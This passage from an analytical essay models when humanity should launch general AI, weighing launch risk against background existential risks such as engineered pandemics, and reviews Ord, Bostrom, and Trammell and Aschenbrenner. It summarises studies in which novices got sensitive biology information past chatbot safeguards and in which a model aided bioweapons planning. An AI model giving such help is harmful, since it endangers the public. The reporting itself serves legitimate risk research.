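But this objection strengthens his case for delay, because the less risk general AI would remove, the less humanity loses by waiting for it. It is a problem mainly for people who want to build general AI soon for the protection it would provide.

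### How far the answer moves

Ord warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* calls even that range surprisingly narrow and suggests that people may have to remain unsure of the order of magnitude. The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters. As before, launch risk starts at 10% and safety progress is 10% a year. The second row is close to Ord's total for all risks except AI, the first is about three times lower, the third is about three times higher, and the last is roughly ten times higher.

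| Background risk before launch, per year | Best wait if AI removes all of it | Best wait if AI removes half | Best wait if AI removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 35 years | 42 years | 58 years |
| 0.09% | 24 years | 31 years | 47 years |
| 0.3% | 12 years | 19 years | 35 years |
| 1% | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |

Someone who thinks background risk is 1% a year, but that AI would remove only a tenth of it, should wait about as long as someone who accepts Ord's total and expects AI to remove all of it. People may therefore agree on a launch date despite disagreeing about how dangerous the world is. Even those who agree about the danger may want to launch decades apart if they disagree about how much of it AI would remove.

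In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord argues that existential risk from climate change has fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*, because the worst emissions path no longer looks realistic and scientists have largely ruled out the most extreme warming. He thinks nuclear risk has risen, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought the nuclear powers closer to war and he expects a new arms race. His evidence on pandemics is mixed, since vaccine development has become much faster but language models may help more people make dangerous pathogens.

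The changes in climate and nuclear risk hardly affect the best launch date, because the original figures were so small. Tripling the risk from nuclear war, from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 per century, would raise background risk by only 0.002 percentage points a year. Tripling the risk from engineered pandemics would raise it by 0.07 points, about 35 times as much. Better estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics would therefore be far more useful for deciding when to launch than better estimates of the risk from nuclear war, unless the nuclear figure is wrong by much more than a factor of three.

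Uncertainty about background risk matters most when safety progress is slow. If launch risk starts at 10% and falls by only 1% of its remaining level each year, humanity should wait 123 years if AI would remove a background risk of 0.03% a year, and 19 years if it would remove 0.09%. If it would remove 0.3%, humanity should launch at once. If humanity waited 123 years because it estimated 0.03%, but the true figure was 0.3%, its chance of survival would be 67%, compared with 90% if it had launched at once.

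Carlsmith's biggest doubt about delaying for several years is that background risk might be much higher during the delay than it is now, and that safe superintelligence would greatly reduce it. The doubt favors an earlier launch only if both are true. If launch risk is 10% and safety progress is 10% a year, launching immediately is best only if general AI would remove background risk of at least 1.1% a year, about twelve times the total rate from Ord's figures. If safety progress is 1% a year, the threshold falls to 0.11%, only slightly above Ord's total.

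## Rising risk as dangerous technologies spread

A background risk that grows by 10% a year is twelve times as high after 25 years. The case for building general AI soon is therefore stronger if it starts from where the danger is heading:

1. The means of mass destruction are becoming cheaper and easier to obtain.
2. As they spread, more people become able to cause a catastrophe.
3. Police forces, regulators and treaties cannot keep up.
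4. General AI could.
5. Therefore each year without general AI adds more risk than the year before.

This diffusion argument bears directly on timing. If it is right, a delay that costs little this year could be reckless in 2045.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The first three premises draw heavily on Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

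Bostrom's main example is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. The government could have closed every physics department, but some of the students would have worked out why. After the first cities burned, the police could have started confiscating glass and batteries, but they would never have found them all. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and the authorities execute anyone they catch with bomb materials.

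The vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is the present one, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely differing motives. A few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million.

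Invented figures can illustrate how the yearly risk rises as a dangerous skill spreads. Suppose 30,000 people could make a pathogen able to end civilization, one person in a million would want to, and anyone with both the skill and the wish has a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year. On average, there would be 0.03 such people, and the risk would be 0.03% a year, close to the rate implied by Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics. If better tools give the skill to 300,000 people, and people are no more likely to be malicious than before, the risk rises to 0.3% a year.

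The diffusion argument is mostly about biology because the risk depends as much on how destructive a technology is as on how many people can use it. Bostrom imagines a bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and thinks most cities would probably survive in such a world. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilization to last only a few years.

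The hypothesis has limited bearing on how soon general AI must be built, though. Bostrom counts as devastation the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts more than ten years. Humanity could recover from either, so the hypothesis could be true while the risk of an existential catastrophe stayed low. (He mentions a stricter version about existential risk but sets it aside.) He also gives no date. The hypothesis is that a black ball will turn up "at some point" if technology keeps advancing, which is compatible with a very safe century. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

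The paper supports premise 4 the least. Bostrom's general remedy is extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance between them. He describes a world in which everyone wears a necklace of cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behavior, and human officers decide how to respond. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. The system needs good image recognition and enormous political power, but not general AI. General AI might find a less oppressive defense, but if it protected people mainly by watching them, it would bring humanity closer to the permanent tyranny that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

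### A growing hazard in the basic model

To put the diffusion argument into the basic model, let background risk start at d₀ and grow at a rate g:

d(t) = d₀ × e^(gt)

The chance of lasting t years is then

e^(−(d₀/g) × (e^(gt) − 1))

The break-even condition keeps its form, with this year's background risk in place of the constant one.

In the standard case, launch risk starts at 10%, safety research cuts it by 10% a year, and background risk starts at 0.1% a year. If background risk stays constant, the best wait is about 23 years. If it grows by 10% a year, the best wait is about 12 years. By then launch risk has fallen to 3.1% and background risk has risen to 0.32% a year, so another year of research would remove about 0.31 percentage points of launch risk, and other dangers would add about the same amount.

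| Yearly growth of background risk | Best wait | Chance of coming through | Chance of lasting 50 years without general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23 years | 96.7% | 95% |
| 2% | 19 years | 96.3% | 92% |
| 5% | 15 years | 95.6% | 80% |
| 10% | 12 years | 94.8% | 23% |
| 20% | 8 years | 93.6% | practically zero |

Ignoring the growth would be a serious mistake. If humanity waited 23 years because it assumed that background risk would stay at 0.1%, but the risk grew by 10% a year, its chance of survival would be 90.4%, hardly better than if it had launched general AI on the first day.

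Yet even in the last row, humanity should wait eight years, because research at first removes far more risk than the delay adds, however fast background risk grows later. On these figures, the diffusion argument supports a deadline for launching general AI, but not launching it today. The argument is a stronger reason to hurry when safety progress is slow. If that progress is 1% a year, the best wait is nine and a half years with constant background risk and about eleven months with background risk that grows by 10% a year.

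The last column shows how strong an assumption a high growth rate is. At 10% a year, humanity has less than a one-in-four chance of lasting fifty years without general AI, a far more pessimistic forecast than Ord's. Someone may accept that forecast, but it results entirely from the assumed growth rate.

The claim that risk is rising is also ambiguous. The growth could add to the total risk people already expected, or it could only shift more of that risk to later decades. Only the first is a reason to hurry. Suppose someone accepts a total background risk of 10% over the next century and then learns that the yearly rate is growing by 2% a year. If the total stays at 10%, the rate must start below the average, at about 0.033%, and reach about 0.24% by the end of the century. The best wait is then about 28 years, five years longer than with a constant rate.

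### When the danger arrives suddenly

Dangerous technologies may not spread smoothly. One example is mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Mirror bacteria pose no risk until somebody makes them, but the risk could then be large because immune systems might fail to recognize them.

If such a jump is permanent, there is still only one best launch date. Suppose background risk is 0.1% a year for ten years and then jumps to a higher level. In the standard case, the best date is just before the jump if the new level is above about 0.38% a year. If the new level is lower, the best date is some time after the jump, because research is still removing more risk than the delay adds.

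The calculation is different if the jump in risk is temporary. Bostrom describes periods of vulnerability that begin when someone discovers an easy means of destruction and end when protective technology catches up. Suppose such a period comes ten years from now, is over quickly, and carries a 5% chance of ending humanity, after which background risk returns to 0.1% a year. Two launch dates are then worth considering. Launching in year 10, just before the danger, gives humanity a 95.4% chance of surviving. Waiting through the danger until year 23, when humanity would have launched anyway, gives it a 91.9% chance.

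Launching in year 11 is worse than either, at 90.8%. By then humanity has already run the risk that an earlier launch would have avoided, and it would be giving up twelve more years of useful safety research with no benefit in return. Here waiting stops being worthwhile as the danger approaches and becomes worthwhile again once the danger has passed, whereas with a constant background risk it would never become worthwhile again.

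Which of the two launch dates is better depends on when the dangerous technology arrives, how dangerous it is, and how quickly general AI could defend against it. If AI gives protection immediately, humanity should launch early when the danger is above about 1.4%, and otherwise accept the danger and launch late. If protection takes five years, humanity has to launch in year 5, when launch risk is still about 6%, and launching early is better only if the danger is above roughly 3.4%.

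Rushing to build general AI before a dangerous technology arrives can lose its whole benefit if the forecast of that arrival is wrong by a few years. If humanity hurries to launch by year 10 and the technology arrives in year 8, people face both risks and have given up research time.

### What AI adds to biological risk so far

Much of the current worry about premises 1 and 2 is that AI chatbots might give ordinary people knowledge that used to take years of training. In the best test of this in a real laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The other had only the internet. For eight weeks the participants worked, without guidance,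 on tasks that stood in for the work of making a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had planned for (about 40% with AI and 19% without). The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterward, which pools all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. So the chatbots of mid-2025 probably didn't transform what a novice could do in a laboratory, but they may well have helped.

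The reason the chatbots helped so little matters more for the future than the result itself. If the obstacle was hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text, better chatbots might not help much more. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, which was another obstacle. Models from 2026 give correct advice more often. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also warn biosecurity professionals against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026 and even weaker evidence about those of 2030.

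AI already helps novices a great deal with biology problems that can be solved at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate on difficult problems as those without. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with AI outscored the experts. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the chatbots' safeguards. One of the researchers behind the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, notes that by early 2025 an OpenAI model was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew how much this would help a novice working in a laboratory.

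Trained scientists who use AI may be a greater concern than novices. They have fewer gaps in their knowledge for AI to fill and are better at spotting bad advice. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on five worrying uses of its chatbot Claude for biological research, and Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that the users were scientists. Premise 2 could be true even if AI never turns a beginner into a virologist, because AI could make trained biologists far more dangerous.

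AI developers also classify their own models by biological risk. Zhang and colleagues note that in Anthropic's own trials, Claude Opus 4 gave people notable help with planning how to acquire bioweapons, which contributed to the company's decision to put the model under stricter safeguards. This kind of classification determines which precautions a company takes. It doesn't give a yearly risk, because the chance of an attack may barely change when a model crosses the threshold and may double while a model stays just below it.

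The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* comes closest to translating laboratory results into outbreak risk. Its forecasters expected that if a future version of the laboratory trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double. If the existential risk from engineered pandemics doubled too, total background risk on Ord's figures would rise from about 0.09% to 0.12% a year, and the best wait in the standard case would fall from 24 years to 21. That assumption is generous, because most outbreaks come nowhere near ending humanity. A hazard that grows by 10% a year doubles about every seven years, so the higher rows of the growth table require repeated doublings.

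Premise 3 is that institutions can't keep up, and so far they haven't. Companies that make DNA can screen orders, and in 2019 Bostrom proposed limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers so that not just anyone could buy a synthesis machine. Gounder finds gaps in American rules on DNA screening and risky research, and points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily when it blocked the five users. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, add that guardrails are hard to design when nobody knows how some AI systems will behave. However, MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article on AI and bioweapons, reports that quite a few scientists consider present safeguards sufficient.

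But a gap in the law is poor evidence that institutions *cannot* keep up. Within a few years, legislators could require every DNA provider to screen its orders, and they would not need general AI to do so. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the ingredients are in every house, so governments have no supply to control. Custom DNA still comes from suppliers that governments can regulate, at least until cheap machines let people make it at home. The diffusion argument depends on cases like "easy nukes", but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about technologies whose supply governments can still regulate.

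### When AI is the source of the danger

The main objection to the diffusion argument is that AI development causes much of the rise in risk that general AI is supposed to stop, so slowing that development would also slow the rise.

Bostrom accepts part of this in his timing paper. He suggests that systems just short of general AI could spread the ability to make new bioweapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between rival powers enough to start a major war. Because medical advances would come more slowly, he expects any dramatic change in death rates at that stage to be an increase. But he draws the opposite lesson from the objection, which is that people should keep further waiting fairly short once AI has reached this stage. In his model, doubling the yearly risk of death to one in twenty shortens the best pauses only modestly, though a larger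 increase would shorten them more.

Whether AI-driven danger is a reason to slow down or to hurry depends on when the slowdown starts. Suppose that AI progress causes all of the 10% yearly growth in background risk, and that a pause stops this growth without slowing safety research. If the pause starts today, background risk stays at 0.1% a year and humanity has a 96.7% chance of surviving if it launches general AI at the best time. If the pause starts in five years, the chance is 95.6%. If it starts in ten years, the chance is 94.8%, less than 0.1 percentage points higher than with no pause, because the pause then holds background risk at almost three times today's level.

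If risk rises as dangerous abilities spread, that supports pausing before they spread and counts against a long pause afterward. Carlsmith makes this point about biological risk, which he thinks may rise significantly as AI spreads the relevant abilities faster than defenses improve. He treats this as an argument for pausing earlier, if people are going to pause at all. He guesses that even in a world that had become more dangerous, the first and easiest gains in AI safety would still be worth pausing for.

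In one respect, these figures make an early pause look better than it is. If humanity wants general AI eventually, development has to resume, and it may then pass through the dangerous stage that the pause put off. Unless people use the pause to build defenses, it only postpones the danger, though that is still better than prolonging it.

People who want to hurry can reply that it is already too late to stop early. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and no later law can recall every copy. A pause would prevent new models but leave the existing ones to spread. Users would also get better at using them. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots working alone often outscored novices working with chatbots, so the novices weren't getting everything the models could offer and could become more capable without a new model.

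This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that a pause would be useless, because a pause would still stop some of the growth in background risk. If a pause that starts today cuts that growth from 10% a year to 5%, the best wait rises from 12 years to 15, and humanity's chance of surviving rises from 94.8% to 95.6%. The evidence on wrong advice also suggests that model quality matters. If chatbots' mistakes were part of what held novices back in mid-2025, freezing the models at that level would have preserved some of the protection, and each more accurate release removes a little more of it.

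Technologies other than AI also contribute to the rising risk. Bostrom's examples in 2019 were amateur biology and DNA synthesis machines, both of which would keep improving during a pause on AI. The more of the rise they account for, the weaker the objection to the diffusion argument, but nobody has a good estimate of their share.

Premise 4 also faces the difficulty that general AI could teach biology and plan experiments better than any chatbot. If its developers released it as freely as some of them release models now, it would spread dangerous skills more effectively than any earlier technology. It would reduce background risk only if somebody controlled who could use it and for what, or if the defenses it made possible covered the whole world before the apocalyptic residual gained its knowledge.

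General AI may itself be a black ball. Bostrom illustrates one way a vulnerable world can destroy itself with a variation on nuclear history. In it, Manhattan Project scientists find a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years of study to settle the question. He writes that they would presumably want to wait, but would also fear that Germany might get the bomb first, and might go ahead.

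## Whether faster progress lowers total risk

In the growth table, background risk depended only on the date, so it was the same in year 10 however fast technology had advanced. If risk depends on the level of technology, slowing down means spending longer at each dangerous level. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. Trammell is an economist, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who runs an investment firm.

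### Less time at each level

In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. It covers every existential risk that people create, including AI. Technology advances without limit and passes through each level once, so speed only changes how long humanity spends at each level. Adding up the risk over all levels gives what they call cumulative risk:

cumulative risk = ∫ (hazard rate at level A) / (speed of progress at level A) dA

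Humanity's chance of survival is e^(−cumulative risk). Because speed is in the denominator, doubling it at every level halves cumulative risk.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage that takes 50 years at the normal pace, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year, and is safe afterward. The total risk over the stage is 9.5%. At double speed, with the same annual risk, the stage takes 25 years and the total risk falls to 4.9%.

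Faster progress can look like a mistake to the people living through it, even when it lowers total risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at normal speed is 0.1% a year for 50 years, then 0.5% a year for another 50, after which humanity is safe. The chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years is about 5%. At double speed, humanity goes through both stages in that time, which raises the chance to 14%. But humanity is then safe, whereas at normal speed the worse stage is still to come, and the total chance is 26%.

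If technology never becomes safe enough, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. A temporary acceleration can't change that, so in this model it either improves humanity's long-term chances or leaves them at zero. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that when long-term survival is impossible, faster growth can shorten civilization's life expectancy, which matters to anyone who values the years before the catastrophe.

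Stopping progress forever is fatal in this model because any constant yearly risk above zero eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks happened often enough, humanity would presumably not survive.

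A temporary pause is very different from permanent stagnation. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, pausing all technology for ten years adds about a 1% chance of catastrophe, the same as a ten-year wait in the basic model. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's essay on the paper, nevertheless treats the paper's argument as one against pauses in general.

The benefit of speed is just as limited. If all progress happened one year earlier, humanity would avoid one year of risk at today's rate, however high the rate becomes later. If today's rate is 0.1% a year, that improves the chance of survival by at most a tenth of a percentage point. So the model supports counting background risk as a disadvantage of delay, but it doesn't make that disadvantage any larger.

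Delaying only AI may add more risk than delaying all technology. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today, and other technologies will have raised it to 0.3% by the time general AI would have arrived. Pausing all technology for a year adds a year at 0.1%. If only AI pauses, the other technologies keep advancing, and humanity spends the extra year at 0.3%.

The effect of a pause on total risk also depends on whether progress catches up afterward. If progress quickly returns to its old path, humanity spends more time at a lower level of technology and no extra time at later levels. If more advanced technology is more dangerous, such a pause lowers cumulative risk, as long as catching up isn't itself dangerous.

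### Why richer societies may pay for safety

The simple model includes no reason why risk would ever fall. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second mechanism, risk can fall because people buy more safety as they get richer. Economists had already proposed that pollution rises and then falls as a country develops, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply this idea to existential risk.

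In this version, A is the most that society could consume with its technology, and x is the share it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

In the simulation, α is 1 and β is 2, so the hazard rate is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of x, the share of output that society consumes. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard rate doubles. If technology doubles and society halves x, it consumes as much as before and spends all the gains on safety, and the hazard rate falls by half.

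A planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety, aiming to make people as well off as possible while giving less weight to the future than to the present. At first people are poor and extra consumption is valuable, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises as technology advances. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less and there is a better future to protect, so the planner gives up more and more consumption and the hazard rate falls.

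In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough. That requires γ, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value, to be above 1. The planner should balance the benefit of 1% more consumption against the harm from the added risk. If γ is 1.5, a typical estimate, that benefit halves each time consumption quadruples. Once the value of the future levels off, the planner should therefore accept only half as much risk after each quadrupling. If γ is below 1, the benefit of consumption and the value of the future grow together, so the hazard rate settles at a constant level and catastrophe is eventually certain.

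Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. Humanity has about a 65% chance of survival from today on, and jumping ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so halving it takes more than 170 years. These results are illustrative, since some of the numbers were picked to make the curve easy to see.

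Faster growth also helps here because people who expect to be much richer later have more to lose, so the planner adopts stricter safety measures before the growth arrives.

### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad is skeptical that humanity is in a brief "time of perils" that will give way to lasting safety. He points out that people who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and that future technology will be more powerful still. He considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for expecting risk to fall, but has several doubts about it.

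Thorstad's first doubt is about what causes the risk. Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, which Thorstad criticizes, assumes that consumption raises the hazard rate and safety goods lower it. That fits climate change, since people burn fuel to consume more. But engineered pandemics and dangerous AI come mainly from advances in technology, so a result about consumption may not apply to them.

Thorstad also doubts that society can always make itself safer by putting more resources into safety. Nobody can stop a large asteroid with today's technology, however many people work on it. Research on deflecting asteroids might increase the risk, because someone could use the same technology to steer one toward Earth.

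Finally, he doubts that society would buy enough safety even if it could. Safety from existential risk benefits everyone, so each country would rather let others pay for it. Politicians who face an election every few years also have little reason to protect the distant future.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. The model answers his first doubt, because technology itself raises the hazard rate in it and good policy can still lower that rate. They deal with the second by assuming that β is greater than α, which means that society can always reduce risk by spending the gains from new technology on safety. They reply that if this assumption is false, civilization is doomed however fast technology advances, unless consumption falls to zero. But their reply concerns whether a catastrophe ever happens, and slower progress could still delay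 one for a long time.

The third doubt, and the most serious for decisions about AI, is that the model assumes a planner who acts for everyone, even though the planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future (a discount rate of 2% a year is enough to produce the curve). In a 2019 forum discussion of the earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argues that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that the risk from general AI depends on how competition and institutions divide effort between speed and safety. Wealth may therefore make a world government more cautious but do little to slow an arms race.

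Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result depends on policy being good, or at least eventually becoming good. They argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy fails so badly, and for so long, that the failure outweighs the benefits of growth. They also cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that governments now spend far too little on preventing existential catastrophe, even by the standards of people who care mainly about the present.

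### When progress itself is dangerous

The danger discussed so far is state risk, which comes from living with a technology. Transition risk comes from developing or launching one, and speed affects it differently.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time that research takes, but multiplies the hazard rate during that time by 2^ζ. In the table, a stretch of research takes ten years at normal speed, with a hazard rate of 1% a year.

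| How the hazard rate responds to speed | Chance of catastrophe at normal speed | Chance at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't change (ζ = 0) | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| It doubles when speed doubles (ζ = 1) | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| It quadruples when speed doubles (ζ = 2) | 9.5% | 18.1% |

The middle row describes a series of experiments that each carry a fixed risk, so running them sooner doesn't change the total. Bostrom's urn is similar if the danger of each ball doesn't depend on when someone draws it. Drawing faster then only means drawing the black ball sooner.

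In the bottom row, faster progress makes each step more dangerous. That could happen with AI if developers had less time to test each system before building the next. Another commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* mentions two arguments of this kind. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argues that safe general AI is harder to build than unsafe general AI and receives less effort, so slower growth gives safety work more time. Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people, so extra resources speed it up more than they speed up work on safe AI.

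The claim that speed doesn't affect transition risk assumes that waiting won't make general AI safer to launch, though added safety is the main benefit of waiting. This is equivalent to setting safety progress to zero in the basic model, in which case humanity should launch at once.

Good policy can offset some of the extra danger, because one set of precautions may cover two risky experiments that happen at the same time. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects against every biology experiment under way. Faster progress can then lower total risk even when ζ is somewhat above 1. Precautions that each laboratory has to take separately, such as safety equipment, can't be shared in this way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model probably exaggerates the benefit of sharing precautions.

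In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimizes cumulative risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. In a passage that 2PM quotes, they add that growth can be too fast if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed. But as long as there is any state risk, the safest growth rate is above zero.

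A simple case shows how the best speed can be above or below the present one. Take the 50-year stage with a state risk of 0.2% a year, and add a transition risk with ζ = 2. At m times the normal speed,

cumulative risk = 0.1 / m + c × m

where c is the cumulative transition risk at normal speed. The best speed is √(0.1 / c). If c is 0.025, humanity should go twice as fast, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 11.8% to 9.5%. If c is 0.4, it should go half as fast, which lowers the chance from 39% to 33%. In neither case should it stop, because the state risk would then build up forever.

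If the best rate of progress is above zero, that is an argument against permanent stagnation, but the best rate could still be far below the current one. Deciding whether AI is advancing too fast requires knowing how much of the danger comes from speed, which the general result does not establish.

### Speeding up AI alone

More fundamentally, the result applies only if every technology and policy that affects risk speeds up together. Building general AI sooner would speed up one technology and might not speed up safety research, laws or treaties.

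Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this limitation themselves. Suppose the hazard rate is the product of two variables. The first, A, is technology that people can speed up and that always adds to the danger. The second, x, stands for protective tools and policies that improve with time, at a pace nobody can change:

hazard rate = A × x, with x = 1 / (1 + t)²

We can scale the example so that the hazard rate starts at 1% a year. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, protection improves faster than danger grows. After 99 years the hazard rate is 0.001% a year, and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving forever. If people speed up A to grow like (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate after 99 years is 0.1% a year. It keeps falling, but so slowly that cumulative risk grows without limit, and humanity's chance of surviving forever is zero.

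If learning to control general AI requires years of experiments and negotiations, developing it faster would mean launching it with less of that work done. AI might also speed up safety research, in which case this argument would exaggerate the danger of moving faster.

In slides for a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner list three beliefs that would together justify preferring faster AI development, even for someone who cares only about reducing cumulative risk:

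1. AI will soon carry out or speed up technological development across the board.
2. The hazard rate depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises not much faster than proportionally with the speed of development.
3. Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

The first is plausible for general AI, which could do research in any field, but laws and treaties might not keep pace. The second is doubtful if the greatest danger is the launch itself and preparation makes the launch safer. The third is hard to believe while companies and countries are racing each other.

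The slides also state that the result has "no bearing" on whether to slow particular parts of AI development or how strictly to regulate its use. A government could therefore accept Trammell and Aschenbrenner's mathematics, encourage technology in general, and still hold back the most dangerous AI systems.

Finishing AI development sooner lowers total risk if the risk depends on the number of years it takes and people can take each step just as safely in less time. *AI acceleration*, an article about the paper in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, overlooks these conditions. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, finishing them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to danger, and it ends by warning that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." But finishing in five years leaves an average of six months for each step instead of two years. If some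 steps are safety research that takes two years, developers who finish in five years will have skipped part of it.

A reply to Aschenbrenner on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, raises a related objection. If risk is low now and the peak in risk ahead is very high, as it may be with general AI, hurrying toward the peak may not help. In the simple model, a high peak is no reason to slow down, because humanity has to cross it anyway. But the reply also suggests lowering the peak by spending a larger share of resources on safety. If that takes time, slowing down can make the peak lower.

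### Which technology comes first

One argument for speeding up general AI in particular is that it could help with other dangerous technologies if it arrived before them. McAleese answers one version of this argument. Bostrom made an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2003, using advanced nanotechnology as his example. He concluded that the way to minimize overall risk seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

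Bostrom returned to the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he noted that it assumes superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people build it. If waiting makes superintelligence safer, it may be better to face the other existential risks first.

A little arithmetic makes the trade-off exact. Let q be the risk from the other technology if humanity faces it without general AI, and suppose that general AI would remove all of it. Launch risk is p₁ if general AI comes first and p₂ if it comes second. Humanity's chance of surviving both is 1 − p₁ in the first case and (1 − q) × (1 − p₂) in the second. So general AI should come first if

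q × (1 − p₂) > p₁ − p₂

Faster progress lowers total risk only if the gain from having AI's protection in time exceeds the risk that hurrying adds to AI's launch.

If the other technology carries a 5% risk and launching general AI carries a 10% risk in either order, humanity's chance of survival is 90% with general AI first and 85.5% with it second. The gain is 4.5 percentage points, so general AI should still come first as long as hurrying raises its launch risk to no more than 14.5%. If general AI would remove only half of the danger from the other technology, that limit falls to about 12.3%.

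Staying below the limit depends on how fast safety progresses. Suppose general AI has to be launched ten years earlier to come first. If safety progress is 1% a year, launch risk is 11% instead of 10%, and hurrying is worthwhile. If it is 10% a year, launch risk is 27%, and hurrying is a serious mistake. Hurrying and waiting are equally good when safety progress is about 3.7% a year.

Hurrying also has to change the order in which the technologies arrive, or people take on extra launch risk without any benefit. If there is only a 20% chance that hurrying changes the order, the expected gain in the example shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to about 0.9.

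The order in which technologies arrive could also be a reason to delay general AI. If safer technologies, such as ways of making people smarter, would help humanity control general AI, it would be better to develop them first.

The argument for building AI first requires speeding up AI relative to the other dangerous technologies, because speeding up every technology equally doesn't change the order in which they arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result doesn't cover that case. Governments could also get the same order by slowing those technologies instead, which would not reduce the time available for safety research.

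## How much AI risk extra time removes

The rate of safety progress is the least known input to the timing models. But in the standard case, lowering it from 10% a year to 0.2% changes the result from a 23-year wait to an immediate launch. Ord offers estimates of background risk, whereas for safety progress, the 10% in Binder's model is an assumption and McAleese's one percentage point a year is a guess.

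### What time can buy

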